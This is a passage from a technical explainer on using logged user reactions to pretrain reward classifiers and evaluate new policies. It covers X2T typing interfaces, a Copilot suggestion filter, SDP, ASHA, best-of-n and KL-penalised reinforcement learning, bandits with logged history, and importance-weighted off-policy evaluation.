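Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its gradient component. The score of button 2 falls by 0.7 times the step size, and the other two scores rise by the same total amount. Button 1 gets twice as much of that rise as button 3 because it was twice as probable. A step of size 1 applied directly to the scores changes the probabilities from (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) to about (0.40, 0.44, 0.16). The real method changes the network's weights instead, which usually moves the probabilities much less per step, but the gradient with respect to the scores is the same.

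A classifier that judged each button separately would learn from the same deletion only that button 2 was wrong. Any change to the other buttons' scores would be a side effect of shared weights. With the softmax, the classifier can learn about a button even from records where the default system picked a different one, which is a large part of why 250 records can be useful. The gradient also depends on how confident the classifier was. If it had given button 2 a probability of 0.05, the deletion would have been expected, and the scores would hardly have moved.

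### Predicting a point on the screen

The gaze version builds in more structure still. Its network does not produce eight separate scores. It predicts a single point on the screen, *g*(*x*), and the probability of a button depends on the distance from that point to the button's known position:

*f*(*u* | *x*) ∝ exp(−distance between *g*(*x*) and the position of *u*).

The input is the 128 numbers that iTracker, the gaze-estimation network behind the default interface, computes from each eye image. The researchers kept iTracker's weights fixed and trained only a small network on top, with one hidden layer of 64 units and two outputs for the coordinates of the point. This small network has fewer than 8,500 weights. The interface averages the points from the ten images before it calculates the probabilities.

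This network trains on the same kept-or-deleted labels as before, so it learns to output the point that best predicts the user's reactions. When the user deletes a word, the gradient moves the point away from that word's button and towards the others, most strongly towards those that were already more probable. When the user keeps a word, the gradient moves the point closer to its button.

This design lets a correction at one button improve predictions at others. If a participant slumps in their chair and every predicted point lands too high on the screen, a few deletions near the top can shift the network's output downwards everywhere. A network with eight unrelated scores would have to learn the same correction separately for each button. The design requires known button positions and an input that corresponds to a place on the screen. Handwriting has no such correspondence, so Gao and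 colleagues used an image-recognition network with a softmax over 27 characters (26 letters and a space).

### When more than one answer would do

The softmax gives wrong results when the number of right actions is not exactly one. If a chatbot has two good replies, each of which 90% of users would accept, a softmax cannot give both a probability of 0.9. The closest it can get is about 0.5 each, and every time a user accepts one reply, training lowers the score of the other. When every candidate is bad, training on a rejection raises the scores of the remaining bad replies.

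The same thing can happen in typing outside the study, when a person wants a word that the screen does not offer. The person would be right to delete all eight words in a row, but the softmax would still divide a total probability of 1 among them. Adding a ninth option meaning "none of these" might fix this.

For open-ended text, designers usually have the classifier score each pair of input and reply separately, so any number of replies can score well or badly. A softmax over all possible replies would be impractical because it would need a score for every one. With separate scoring, however, a rejected reply is no longer direct evidence in favour of any other. A chatbot's classifier therefore needs many more examples to learn which features of a reply people like, but it can draw on data from many users in a way that a personal gaze interface cannot.

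### Hiding, ranking and reinforcement learning

A designer can use the same acceptance probabilities in several other ways, some of which make the new system's behaviour differ much more from the logged behaviour. The less the new system behaves like the default one, the more the classifier has to extrapolate beyond what the log covers.

Hiding is the most cautious use of the classifier. The old system still makes every choice, and the classifier only blocks those with a low chance of acceptance. The filter designed for Copilot works this way. Jackson and colleagues describe a similar rule for Cursor's Tab, which shows a suggestion only when the model is confident enough. The threshold should depend on how much time an accepted suggestion saves and a rejected one wastes. If these are 3 seconds and 1 second, a suggestion is worth showing when 3*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 0.25. Hiding never makes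 any action more frequent than before. But it only works where doing nothing is acceptable, as it is for code suggestions. A gaze typist who sees no word appear has to try again. The designer also gets no reactions to hidden suggestions, and so cannot learn from them whether the filter was wrong.

Ranking goes further. The existing system produces *n* candidates and the classifier picks the one with the highest score, a method known as best-of-*n*. An answer can win only if the old system produced it, and its probability can grow at most *n*-fold. The usual measure of the overall change is the KL divergence, the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new system's actions, which is zero when the two systems behave identically. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that for best-of-*n* it is at most

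log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

This comes to 0.64 for 4 candidates and 3.6 for 100, so the limit rises slowly with the number of candidates. The formula, which earlier work treated as exact, can greatly overstate the change when there are few possible answers. With two equally likely answers, the true value never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however many candidates the system draws.

Hiding and ranking leave the underlying system as it was. In reinforcement learning, the designer retrains the system itself so that it produces actions with higher reward *R*, which the classifier supplies. To stop it from drifting too far, designers of language models commonly subtract a penalty and maximise

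average *R* − *β* × KL divergence from the old system,

where *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible policy is then

π(*u* | *x*) ∝ π̄(*u* | *x*) exp(*R*/*β*).

For the proof, we call this policy π\* and write the objective in terms of it. The objective is then a constant minus *β* times the KL divergence between the trained policy and π\*. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so no other policy does better. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof for agents that go through a sequence of states.

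X2T's rule is the special case in which the reward is the logarithm of the acceptance probability *p* and *β* is 1. Then exp(*R*/*β*) equals *p*, and the formula becomes the product of the classifier's and the default system's probabilities. An interface with eight buttons can calculate this policy directly, but a language model has too many possible answers, so designers have to approximate the same kind of target through training or by sampling candidates.

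Using the logarithm of *p* as the reward gives an action with no chance of acceptance a weight of zero. If the designer used *p* itself, again with *β* = 1, that action would keep more than a third of the weight of an equally common action that users always accept, because exp(0)/exp(1) is about 0.37.

The table applies each use to the three buttons from before. The last column gives the most that any one action's probability could grow in this example if the classifier were certain that users would accept it, holding the formula's denominator fixed where there is one:

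| Use of the classifier | Button 1 | Button 2 | Button 3 | Limit on growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (default system) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | – |
| Hide actions scoring below 0.5 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | no growth |
| X2T's product, drawn at random | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 3-fold |
| Best of 4 candidates | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.002 | 4-fold |
| Reinforcement learning, log reward, *β* = 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.01 | 6-fold |
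| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 0 | 1 | 0 | none |

With hiding, the interface does nothing in the remaining 70% of cases. Always choosing the button with the highest product, as the gaze interface does, would also give button 2 a probability of 1 here, though the default system still affects which button has the highest product.

The three-button example understates the differences because the default system already picked each button fairly often. With text, the old system might have had a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing a particular paragraph. Ranking 16 candidates can raise that to at most 16 in a trillion, whereas reinforcement learning with a weak penalty, or none, can make the paragraph the standard reply. Korbak and colleagues point out that without a penalty the ideal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, even if the scores capture human preferences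 perfectly. Unpenalised reinforcement learning therefore allows the largest departure from the log and makes the system depend most heavily on scores that no logged reaction has tested.

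## How much live interaction the log saved in experiments

To test whether pretraining reduces the live interaction that X2T needs, researchers have to compare two versions of the interface that differ only in whether the classifier trained on the log. Gao and colleagues made this comparison in the handwriting study, with its replayed drawings and automatic deletions. They ran the full method against three versions that each lacked one part:

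| Version | Change | Accuracy compared with the full method |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | Classifier starts with random weights | Lower at first, about the same later |
| No default system | All 27 characters get equal prior probability | Lower throughout |
| No live learning | Pretrained weights stay frozen | About the same at first, lower later |

So pretraining helped at the start and made little difference once the interface had collected some live data. Gao and colleagues plot accuracy over time and give no count of interactions saved. Such a count could mean how long the advantage lasts, or how many mistakes it prevents:

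mistakes avoided = Σ [ accuracy with pretraining − accuracy without ], summed over live interactions.

The number of interactions over which pretraining helps can be very different from the number of errors it prevents. If the pretrained version began 10 percentage points more accurate and its lead shrank steadily to zero over 300 characters, the advantage would last 300 interactions but prevent only 15 wrong characters.

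The study's settings suggest that the gap between the pretrained and randomly initialized versions lasts for at least about the first 100 characters, because live training starts only after 100 records. Until then, the classifier that starts with random weights keeps them. It usually gives all characters similar scores, which leaves the default system's choices almost unchanged, so the experiment in effect compares the pretrained interface with the default one. A minimum of 4 records, as in the gaze study, would have let the randomly initialized version start learning sooner and might have narrowed the gap.

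Pretraining also gives the classifier more training steps, apart from any information in the log. Twenty passes through 1,000 records in batches of 128 make about 160 steps. In live use the classifier takes one step per character after the first 100, so without pretraining it needs about 260 characters to reach the same number. The extra steps can't be the whole explanation. In the workshop version of the study, Gao and colleagues removed the limit on steps by retraining the classifier to convergence after every interaction, and pretraining still helped, though only at the start.

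### Why the frozen classifier fell behind

Gao and colleagues conclude from the frozen version that X2T learns better from its own mistakes than from those of the default interface. The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because the frozen classifier lacked data from the new interface but also had less data in total, and all of it was older. A stricter test would have given it an equal number of fresh records from the default interface.

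The log's age mattered because the researchers had deliberately made the handwriting drift. They added the same small velocity to every segment of a drawing, which stretched the character in one direction, and changed that velocity by a random amount at each time step. These random changes accumulate, and the typical size of their total grows with the square root of the number of steps, so the distortion after 900 steps is about three times that after 100. A classifier that stops learning would fall behind whichever interface had produced its log. The drift also limits how long a log stays useful, so pretraining might help for longer with a person whose writing is stable.

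The version without the default system replaces that system's factor with equal probabilities, which removes both the image recogniser and the language model. The published comparison does not separate their contributions. An interface that chooses among eight words by gaze, with no language model, might lose less from the same change.

### The gaze study

The gaze study provides better evidence that X2T works for real users, but less evidence about pretraining. Each of the 12 participants completed three phases of 250 selections. In the first, they used the default interface to fill the log. They then used X2T for one phase and the default interface for another, with half starting on each, so that practice and fatigue would affect both interfaces equally.

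X2T was more accurate than the default interface for 10 of the 12 participants. The statistical test gave *F*(1, 11) = 17.23, with *p* < 0.01. When a study compares two conditions on the same *n* people, *F* has a simple interpretation:

√(*F*/*n*) = average improvement / standard deviation of the improvements.

Here the ratio is √(17.23/12), or about 1.2, so the average gain was somewhat larger than the typical variation in gains between people. In the handwriting study, where *F*(1, 59) was 37.46, the ratio is about 0.8. The workshop version's *F* of 309.95 for handwriting gives a ratio of 2.3. Full retraining after each interaction may have made the gains larger or more uniform, but we can't tell which from the ratio alone.

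The improvement was smaller for participants whose default interface already worked well. One participant's lighting changed during the session. For that person, the researchers used the default interface's results from the first phase, when it had done much better, a choice that favoured the default interface.

The two interfaces began with the same accuracy. The default interface then became less accurate, probably because participants moved their heads and the lighting changed, while X2T roughly kept its initial accuracy. Participants nevertheless felt that X2T had improved over time, rating that statement 4.75 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, against 3.17 for the default interface.

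None of this isolates pretraining, because nobody used X2T without a log. X2T differed from the default interface in having a pretrained classifier and in learning during use, and the growing gap over the session points mainly to the learning. The equal start even suggests that the 250 logged records added little at first. Gao and colleagues had expected X2T to outperform the default interface from the outset, by combining it with the pretrained classifier. (The published curves average over 20 interactions, so they could hide a very brief lead.)

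The log had more to correct in the handwriting study than in the gaze study. For handwriting, the researchers deliberately trained the default recogniser on a different collection of characters, so 1,000 records of a person's own writing could reveal many of its errors. For gaze, they recalibrated the default interface to the participant at the beginning of each condition. A log can add little to a newly calibrated interface, and should help more when the calibration is old or was never specific to the user.

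Gao and colleagues report that X2T learned to outperform the default interface in under 30 minutes, about 17 of which were spent recording the log. Someone who already types with the default interface every day produces a log without spending extra time, but the participants had to complete an extra phase to make one. For a new user with no history, pretraining moves part of the learning to an earlier session without shortening the total time.

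### The brain-implant pilot

In the pilot with a brain implant, X2T chose the right button in 60.7% of 300 selections, compared with 46.3% for the default interface. With four buttons, guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The difference was largest for the top button. When the participant wanted it, X2T chose it 70.2% of the time and the default interface never did.

The top button may account for the entire improvement. X2T made about 182 correct selections and the default interface about 139. If the participant wanted each button equally often, the top button was the target 75 times, and X2T got about 53 of those right while the default interface got none. The default interface would then have done slightly better on the other three buttons, with 139 correct selections out of 225 to X2T's 129. On that assumption, X2T fixed one failure and did not improve the interface in general.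 Gao and colleagues think the failure probably came from changes in how the software processed the brain signals, or from other drift.

The comparison also gave X2T newer data than the default interface had. The researchers trained the default interface on 3,686 samples recorded before 26 February 2021. They then copied its network weights into X2T's classifier and pretrained the classifier on another 2,913 samples from sessions on 26 February and 5 March. The test took place on 13 March. Retraining the default interface on those two sessions with the true targets might also have fixed the top button.

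Two further choices favoured X2T. The backspaces were automated, so they contained no human errors. The researchers also tested the default interface afterwards by replaying brain signals that the participant had produced while using X2T, and people adapt their signals to the interface they are using. The pilot shows that the approach can work with an implant, but it had one participant and no version of X2T without the log, so it does not show how much live interaction pretraining saved.

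### Evaluating a filter without a live trial

Mozannar and colleagues got more use out of a log by giving the new system a narrower task. Their Copilot filter only hides suggestions, using a method they call conditional suggestion display from human feedback (CDHF).

The log came from 535 Microsoft programmers who agreed to share two weeks of their Python work. It covers about 168,800 suggestions, of which they accepted roughly a fifth. The researchers first derived a break-even acceptance probability that takes waiting and editing into account:

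*P*\* = (time to check the suggestion + time spent waiting for it) / (time to write the code unaided − time to edit an accepted suggestion).

If checking takes 3 seconds, waiting takes none, writing takes 20 and editing takes 5, then *P*\* is 3/15, or 0.2. This assumes that a rejected suggestion does nothing to help the programmer. In practice, the log did not allow good estimates of the times. The best model of checking time explained only 13% of its variation. The filter therefore uses fixed thresholds on the acceptance probability, and works in two stages:

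1. When the programmer pauses, one classifier estimates the chance of acceptance from the existing code and recent activity alone. If the estimate is close enough to 0 or 1, the filter decides immediately, and a decision to hide means that Copilot need not generate anything.
2. Otherwise Copilot generates a suggestion. Another classifier, which also takes the suggestion into account, makes the decision.

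The researchers chose the thresholds to hide as many suggestions as possible while keeping the share of hidden suggestions that programmers would have rejected above a set level, such as 95%. They could check this on held-out parts of the log, because Copilot had in fact shown every suggestion and the log recorded each reaction. The table converts two of their results into counts per 1,000 suggestions, starting from the test set's acceptance rate of 22.5%:

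| | Cautious filter | Aggressive filter |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 253 | 529 |
| Hidden, and rejected in the log | 240 | 483 |
| Hidden, but accepted in the log | 13 | 46 |
| Still shown | 747 | 471 |
| Acceptance rate of those still shown | 28% | 38% |

The cautious filter removes almost a third of the rejections and loses 6% of the acceptances. It also avoids generating 12.9% of the suggestions. The aggressive filter, which generates every suggestion before deciding, removes more than 60% of the rejections but loses a fifth of the acceptances.

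Mozannar and colleagues report a higher acceptance rate for the aggressive filter, 45.6%, which they expect to be an overestimate. Part of the difference comes from an error in their formula. The 46 lost acceptances are 4.6% of all suggestions, but the formula subtracts 4.6% of accepted suggestions, which is only about 10. The same error raises the cautious filter's gain from about 5.8 percentage points to the reported 7.2.

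The classifier behind these results is only moderately accurate. On programmers it had not seen before, it predicted the reaction correctly 81.1% of the time, compared with 78.9% for always predicting rejection. It is more useful for ranking. Given one accepted and one rejected suggestion, it scored the accepted one higher 78% of the time (a measure called AUC). A filter needs only the bottom of this ranking to be reliable, and some of the suggestions there are easy to recognise. In a separate study of 21 programmers, the model's likely rejections included single brackets and completions that began in the middle of a word, such as "lass LogisticRegression:" for someone already typing "class".

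The classifier's AUC was 0.69 with 1,688 training records, 0.75 with a quarter of the training data, and 0.78 with all of it. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, so the first 1,688 records supplied about two thirds of the gain over guessing. The average programmer in the log saw about 316 suggestions in two weeks and would need about eleven weeks to produce that many records. Pooling data from many users makes such a log available immediately and sacrifices little accuracy here, since allowing the classifier to learn about individual programmers raised AUC only from 0.780 to 0.795.

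A log can replace a live trial for some questions about a filter but not for others. It contains the programmer's reaction to each suggestion the filter would have hidden, but not what they would have done next if nothing had appeared. The classifier also uses the programmer's last five reactions, and a live filter would remove many of the rejections from that history. Above all, the log does not show whether programmers would finish sooner with the filter. They might not, because some rejected suggestions may still give them an idea, and dismissing a bad one may take almost no time. GitHub later put a minimal version of the filter into Copilot and found that similar filters increase the acceptance rate. Hiding suggestions that programmers are likely to reject should raise that rate almost automatically, so the finding is little evidence of higher productivity.

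### Pretraining without any reactions

A log can reduce the amount of human feedback needed even if it contains no human reactions. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2025) introduces Sub-optimal Data Pre-training (SDP), which starts from records of a simulated robot moving at random. SDP gives every record the lowest possible reward, on the assumption that random movement almost never achieves anything.

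In most of their experiments, the robot learns from comparisons. A person sees two short clips of its behaviour and picks the better one. A reward model predicts that choice from the total reward, *R*₁ or *R*₂, that it assigns to each clip:

probability of preferring clip 1 = exp(*R*₁) / [ exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂) ].

A new reward model gives arbitrary scores to everything, including useless flailing, and normally only human comparisons can correct them. SDP first trains the reward model on 50,000 records labelled with the minimum reward, which teaches it to score flailing low. The robot then trains and acts for a while before anyone gives feedback. This changes its behaviour, so people don't use their first comparisons on random movements that the reward model already scores low.

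Muslimani and Taylor added SDP to four existing algorithms on nine simulated tasks. It significantly improved final performance or speed of learning in 23 of the 36 combinations and never made either significantly worse. The table shows final results for one of the algorithms, PEBBLE:

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE alone | With SDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart (score) | 48 | 226 | 534 |
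| Walk on two legs (score) | 100 | 174 | 490 |
| Run as a "cheetah" (score) | 200 | 583 | 705 |
| Hammer a nail (success rate) | 7,500 | 10% | 66% |

The difference in final score for the cheetah was not statistically significant. PEBBLE also had the random-movement data in these experiments, so the improvement comes from how SDP uses the data.

Each pair of methods received the same number of comparisons, so the results show that SDP performs better with the same feedback, but not how much feedback it saves. Measuring the saving would require giving PEBBLE more comparisons until it performed as well as SDP. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which a simulated judge rated single clips, where SDP's final performance with as few as 60 ratings was comparable to that of a robot trained directly on the true reward.

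Most of the judges were programs, but 16 people took part in a separate study. Twelve of the 16 had a background in AI or machine learning. Seven people judged a swinging pendulum and 12 judged the pole on a cart, with three doing both. They made 40 comparisons for the pendulum or 48 for the cart, and a session took 1 to 1.5 hours. SDP significantly outperformed PEBBLE on both tasks, in final performance or learning speed. The researchers chose these tasks because they need few comparisons. The harder tasks, where saving human time would matter most, had only simulated judges.

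SDP works only if the unlabelled data is bad. When Muslimani and Taylor gave it records from a fully trained robot and labelled them with the minimum reward, it failed. A typing log has the same problem because a usable default interface is right much of the time, and labelling all its choices 0 would train the classifier to avoid correct words. SDP suits cases where a designer has many records of failed behaviour and no reactions to it. The minimum reward is also only a first guess, so the algorithm replaces the old labels with the reward model's new predictions as human feedback improves the model. Performance drops without this relabelling.

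### Practising before the user arrives

ASHA, the interface for directing a robot arm by gaze, doesn't need a log of reactions for its main pretraining either. The simulated arm practises flipping switches or reaching for bottles, using rewards the researchers programmed, and learns behaviours each controlled by three numbers. In live use, the interface derives these numbers from the person's gaze, and the pretrained network computes the forces on the arm's seven joints.

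Chen and colleagues also made better use of each button press, which can supply training targets for every moment of several attempts. When the person marks an attempt as successful, the system records which switch or bottle the arm reached, calculates the movements the pretrained network would have made to get there directly, and trains the gaze interpreter to produce them. It relabels any earlier failed attempts at the same task in the same way, because the person's goal is now known.

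Twelve people tested ASHA against an interface with the same pretrained movements but no live learning. Both interfaces also started with a small set of gaze data from the participant, recorded while they watched six or eight videos of the arm at work. The two interfaces performed equally at first, and ASHA pulled ahead after 20 attempts, or a little over four minutes at 13 seconds per attempt. The full 50 attempts took 11 minutes, and ASHA's success rate was significantly higher on both tasks. Like X2T's gaze study, this comparison measures the value of live learning, since both interfaces had the pretraining.

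To isolate pretraining, Chen and colleagues used simulated users, whose input was the position of the target plus random noise. The table gives success rates over 100 attempts:

| Version | Switches | Bottles |
|---|---|---|
| ASHA | 83% | 79% |
| Pretrained movements, no live learning | 50% | 53% |
| ASHA without relabelled failures | 54% | 55% |
| Standard reinforcement learning from scratch | 0% | 0% |

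Without pretraining, the system never succeeded. Pretraining made much less difference in X2T's handwriting study, where the version without it soon caught up. Even without a log, X2T can fall back on the default system's choices, and it gets a reaction to every character. A robot arm that starts from scratch has to find a sequence of useful movements before it receives any positive feedback.

The pretraining was long. For the switches, the arm practised for a million simulated steps, which would have taken 18 hours at the speed of the user study, where 200 steps took about 13 seconds. For the bottles, it would have taken about 57 hours, and the researchers also supplied 5,000 demonstrations from a scripted program. The designer also has to know in advance roughly which tasks people will want and write a reward for each.

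### What each design saves

The four designs reduce different costs:

| Design | Training before live use | Main saving |
|---|---|---|
| X2T | One person's reactions to the default interface | Early mistakes |
| SDP | Random behaviour labelled as worthless | Human comparisons or ratings |
| ASHA | Practice on tasks with programmed rewards | Hours of robot practice with a person present |
| CDHF | Many programmers' reactions to Copilot | A live trial to choose the filter's thresholds |

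The size of X2T's saving is the least certain, because the only experiment that isolates it used replayed drawings and has no published count. The saving could still matter, because users may abandon an interface that works badly on the first day, even if it would have caught up after a few hundred selections. SDP's saving matters most where a person has to stop and judge, since each comparison takes time they could spend on something else. ASHA's live learning would be impractical without the pretraining. CDHF can avoid a live trial at the design stage because it only removes suggestions that programmers have already seen and reacted to. This method can't check a system that proposes new actions if the log holds no reactions to them.

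## Actions the default system rarely or never took

A new system can improve on the default system only by choosing different actions, and the log has the fewest records of actions the default system rarely took. The log's value therefore depends on its coverage. To isolate the effect of coverage, the discussion below first assumes that people react to each action exactly as they did in the log.

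### How many live trials a logged record replaces

Bandit theory estimates how many live trials an action needs in the simplest case, where the same situation keeps recurring and the system chooses from a fixed set of actions. Suppose users accept the best action 80% of the time and another action 70% of the time. The second action's shortfall, Δ, is 0.1. A learning algorithm has to try the second action on the order of (log *T*)/Δ² times to establish that it is worse, where *T* is the number of live interactions. Smaller shortfalls are harder to detect, and a system that will be in use for longer needs stronger evidence before it abandons an action. Each trial loses Δ acceptances on average, so the total loss is on the order of (log *T*)/Δ.

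If the log already holds *n* trials of the worse action, they count towards the number required:

loss = Δ × max(log *T*/Δ² − *n*, 0) = max(log *T*/Δ − *n*Δ, 0).

Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with History*, proposed algorithms that use logged trials in this way and proved that a logarithmic amount of history can stop the loss from growing with *T*. Cheung and Lyu (2024), in *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, stated the bound in the form above and proved that it is nearly tight, meaning that no algorithm that performs reasonably in every case can do much better.

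Here are the results for *T* = 10,000 and Δ = 0.1, with constants dropped:

| Logged trials of the worse action | Live trials still needed | Accepted actions lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 921 | 92 |
| 500 | 421 | 42 |
| 921 or more | 0 | 0 |

The constants matter in practice. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) gives a bound that includes them, which requires about 4,700 trials instead of 921 for two actions and a guarantee that holds with 98% probability. The table is therefore a guide to how the loss changes with *n*, but it predicts the size of the loss poorly.

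*Artificial Replay*, by Banerjee, Sinclair and colleagues (2022), describes an algorithm that uses logged trials in place of live ones. The system picks an action and looks for an unused record of it in the log. If it finds one, it learns from that record and picks again. Otherwise, it takes the action live. Banerjee and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of learning algorithms, this loses exactly as much reward as loading the whole log at the start, so the unused records would have made no difference. For example, if a log has 100,000 records of an action and 900 are enough to reject it, the other 99,100 do not reduce the lost reward.

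The count *n* is separate for each action. If a log has 100,000 records of action A and none of action B, the loss from trying B stays at 92. This can be easy to miss when the log is very large.

A lopsided log can even make the first days after launch worse. Popular algorithms called "optimistic" compute a confidence interval for each action's acceptance rate and pick the action whose interval has the highest upper end, so they treat an untested action as possibly excellent. If the log holds many records of the good action and none of the bad one, the good action's interval is narrow and the bad one's is wide, and the system tries the bad action repeatedly until its interval shrinks. With Sentenac and colleagues' intervals and the acceptance rates above, this takes about 270 trials in a row if the log has 1,000 records of the good action, and about 960 if it has 100,000. *Dual-Mandate Patrols*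 (2020), a paper on planning ranger patrols against poaching, describes the same problem. Its algorithm uses the log to estimate each action's average reward but computes the interval's width from live trials alone.

A pessimistic algorithm picks the action whose interval has the highest *lower* end. It avoids the untested action and performs about as well as the default system from the first day, but may never discover that a rarely logged action is the best one. Sentenac and colleagues prove that pessimism is safer over short periods with an uneven log, and that optimism does better over long ones. Their own algorithm switches between the two using a budget that grows with every cautious choice. It makes an optimistic choice only when the budget is large enough to keep total reward close to what caution would have earned. At any point, it does nearly as well as the better of pessimism and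 optimism. A gaze typist who makes a few hundred selections in a session has good reason to prefer caution, while a service with millions of users can within hours make up the reward it loses by exploring.

### How a classifier fills the gaps

Counting trials of each action does not help when situations never repeat. No two eye images are identical, so a typing log contains at most one trial for any pair of image and word. A reward classifier predicts the user's reaction to a new pair by generalising from records of similar pairs.

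Theorists study a simple version in which the expected reward is a weighted sum of *d* features of the action. The system has to learn the weights, and each logged action provides information about the weights of all its features. The system can therefore accurately predict the reward of an action that never appears in the log, as long as other logged actions have its features in enough different combinations. The loss during live learning depends on how many directions in the space of features the log covers poorly. With *k* such directions and *T* live rounds, earlier analyses limited the loss to the order of √(*dkT*). Chandak, Tkachuk and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian-Width Bounds for Offline-to-Online Linear Bandits*, reduce this to *k*√*T* and show that in a standard case no algorithm can improve on it except by logarithmic factors. With 100 features and 4 poorly covered directions,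 the new limit is a fifth of the old one, and the live problem is as hard as one with only 4 features.

This result applies only if the log is very large. Chandak and colleagues' definition requires coverage of at least (*d* − *k*)*T*/*k* in each of the other directions. For 10,000 live interactions and the numbers above, that means at least 23 million logged actions, though a smaller log would still help somewhat. The system has to learn about the poorly covered directions from live use. In simulations with five features, *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) found that estimates in such directions depended almost entirely on live data, even though the system also had 2,000 logged records.

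Because X2T's gaze classifier predicts a point on the screen, it can compute a probability for the bottom word even if the default interface never typed that word. This works if the relation between eye images and screen positions continues smoothly to the bottom of the screen. But if the person's eyelids cover part of the iris when they look down, the relation may change where the log has no records.

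Training would not reveal a wrong prediction about an action far from every logged record, because the cross-entropy loss is summed only over those records. The model extends whatever pattern fitted them. Suppose a coding assistant's log contains suggestions of one to five lines, and acceptance rises steadily with length from 20% to 40%. A logistic model that fits these rates perfectly would give a 30-line suggestion a 99.7% chance of acceptance. More records of short suggestions would only make the slope estimate more precise. A system that picks the highest-scoring action would then choose long suggestions whenever it could.

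Researchers at Meta had a chance to compare such predictions with live results. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, trained a classifier on logged conversations to predict whether the user would return within six hours. They then ran new versions of the assistant on 4,832 fixed cases and scored the answers, before any user had seen those versions. Live experiments later measured how each new version changed engagement over seven days. The table covers 113 comparisons from eight experiments:

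| Prediction | F1 score | Predicted a significant change in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|
| Raw classifier score | 34.3% | 31 times |
| Complete method, with calibration | 81.1% | never |

(F1 is higher when predictions are correct and lower when they miss real effects.) The complete method includes a calibration step, which converts differences in score into expected differences in engagement. Calibration requires the results of earlier live experiments, so the improvement depended on having them. We also can't attribute all 31 errors to poor coverage. A return within six hours is a different outcome from engagement over a week, and the raw score reached 75.8% on a separate set of 286 comparisons, which included data used to develop the method. Still, the gap between 75.8% and 34.3% shows that a classifier can look reliable on one group of new systems and fail on another.

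### Estimating acceptance before launch

A designer who distrusts the classifier can estimate a new policy's acceptance rate from the logged reactions alone. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation, because the data come from a different policy. The basic method is importance weighting, which gives each record the weight

*w* = probability that the new policy picks the action / probability that the default system picked it,

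and averages *w* × *r*, the weighted reward, over the log. Actions that the new policy will take more often count for more.

Suppose the default system picks A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and the new policy reverses these shares:

| Action | Logged | Accepted | Weight | Weighted acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 720 | 0.1/0.9 = 0.11 | 80 |
| B | 100 | 90 | 0.9/0.1 = 9 | 810 |

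The estimate is 890/1,000, or 0.89, compared with 0.81 for the default system. It makes no assumptions about what kind of action people like. But nearly all of it comes from the 100 records of B, and a common measure of how much information remains is

effective number of records = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*² = 1,000² / 8,111 ≈ 123.

The 1,000 logged records give only as much information as about 123 records collected under the new policy. The margin of error is between 5 and 6 percentage points, instead of about 2.

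The probabilities must be those that applied to each input. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Offline Causal Inference and Online Bandit Learning for Data Driven Decision*, give an example in which a company can place an advertisement below a video or below an image. In its log of 400 users, those who like videos mostly saw the advertisement below videos:

| | Users who like videos | Users who dislike videos | Overall click rate |
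|---|---|---|---|
| Below a video | 10% of 150 | 2% of 50 | 8% |
| Below an image | 12% of 50 | 4% of 150 | 6% |

The image is better for both kinds of user, but the video looks better overall because it was shown mainly to people who click more. Weighting each record by the inverse of the placement probability for that kind of user (75% or 25%) changes the estimates to 6% for the video and 8% for the image. The weighted estimates can still be wrong when samples are small. Three more clicks among the 50 users who dislike videos and saw one would make the video's estimate higher than the image's.

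For this reason, Ye and colleagues use the log only as a starting point and continue to learn live. In their example of 10,000 new users, the best placement would earn $900 at a dollar per click. Compared with that, choosing by the overall click rate lost about $226 on average, choosing by the corrected log lost $52, and an ordinary live test with 4,000 users lost $60. Combining the corrected log with live learning lost less than $6.

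### When the weights do not exist

If the default system never picks B, the log has no records that could receive a weight of 9. Suppose all 1,000 records are of A, and users accepted 800 times. Each record has a weight of 0.1, so the estimate is 0.08. Some designers divide by the total weight instead of the number of records, which gives 0.80, but this is just the acceptance rate of A. The new policy's true rate could be anything from 0.08, if users never accept B, to 0.98, if they always do. More records of A would not narrow this range. The failure is detectable here because the weights average 0.1 when they should average about 1.

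A default system that always takes its top choice never tries the other actions for a given input. In X2T's gaze study, the default interface gave one word a probability of 1 for any given image and the other seven a probability of 0. Even if the log contains many records of all eight words, importance weighting is impossible for a policy that chooses a different word for the same image. X2T therefore has to rely on its classifier to generalise.

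The method can also fail if the default system chose at random but nobody stored its probabilities. When all the inputs are alike, the designer can estimate each action's probability by counting how often it was chosen (for example, 900 times out of 1,000). Otherwise they have to train another model to predict the default system's choices, and errors in that model make the weights wrong. If B's true probability was 10% and the model estimates 20%, every weight for B is half what it should be.

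### Correcting the classifier with logged reactions

Doubly robust estimation combines the classifier with the weights. Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, give this formula for language models, which in the notation used here is

estimate = classifier's prediction for the new policy + average of *w* × (*r* − *p*),

where *p* is the classifier's prediction for the logged action. The second term measures how wrong the classifier was on the log, with most weight on the actions that the new policy prefers.

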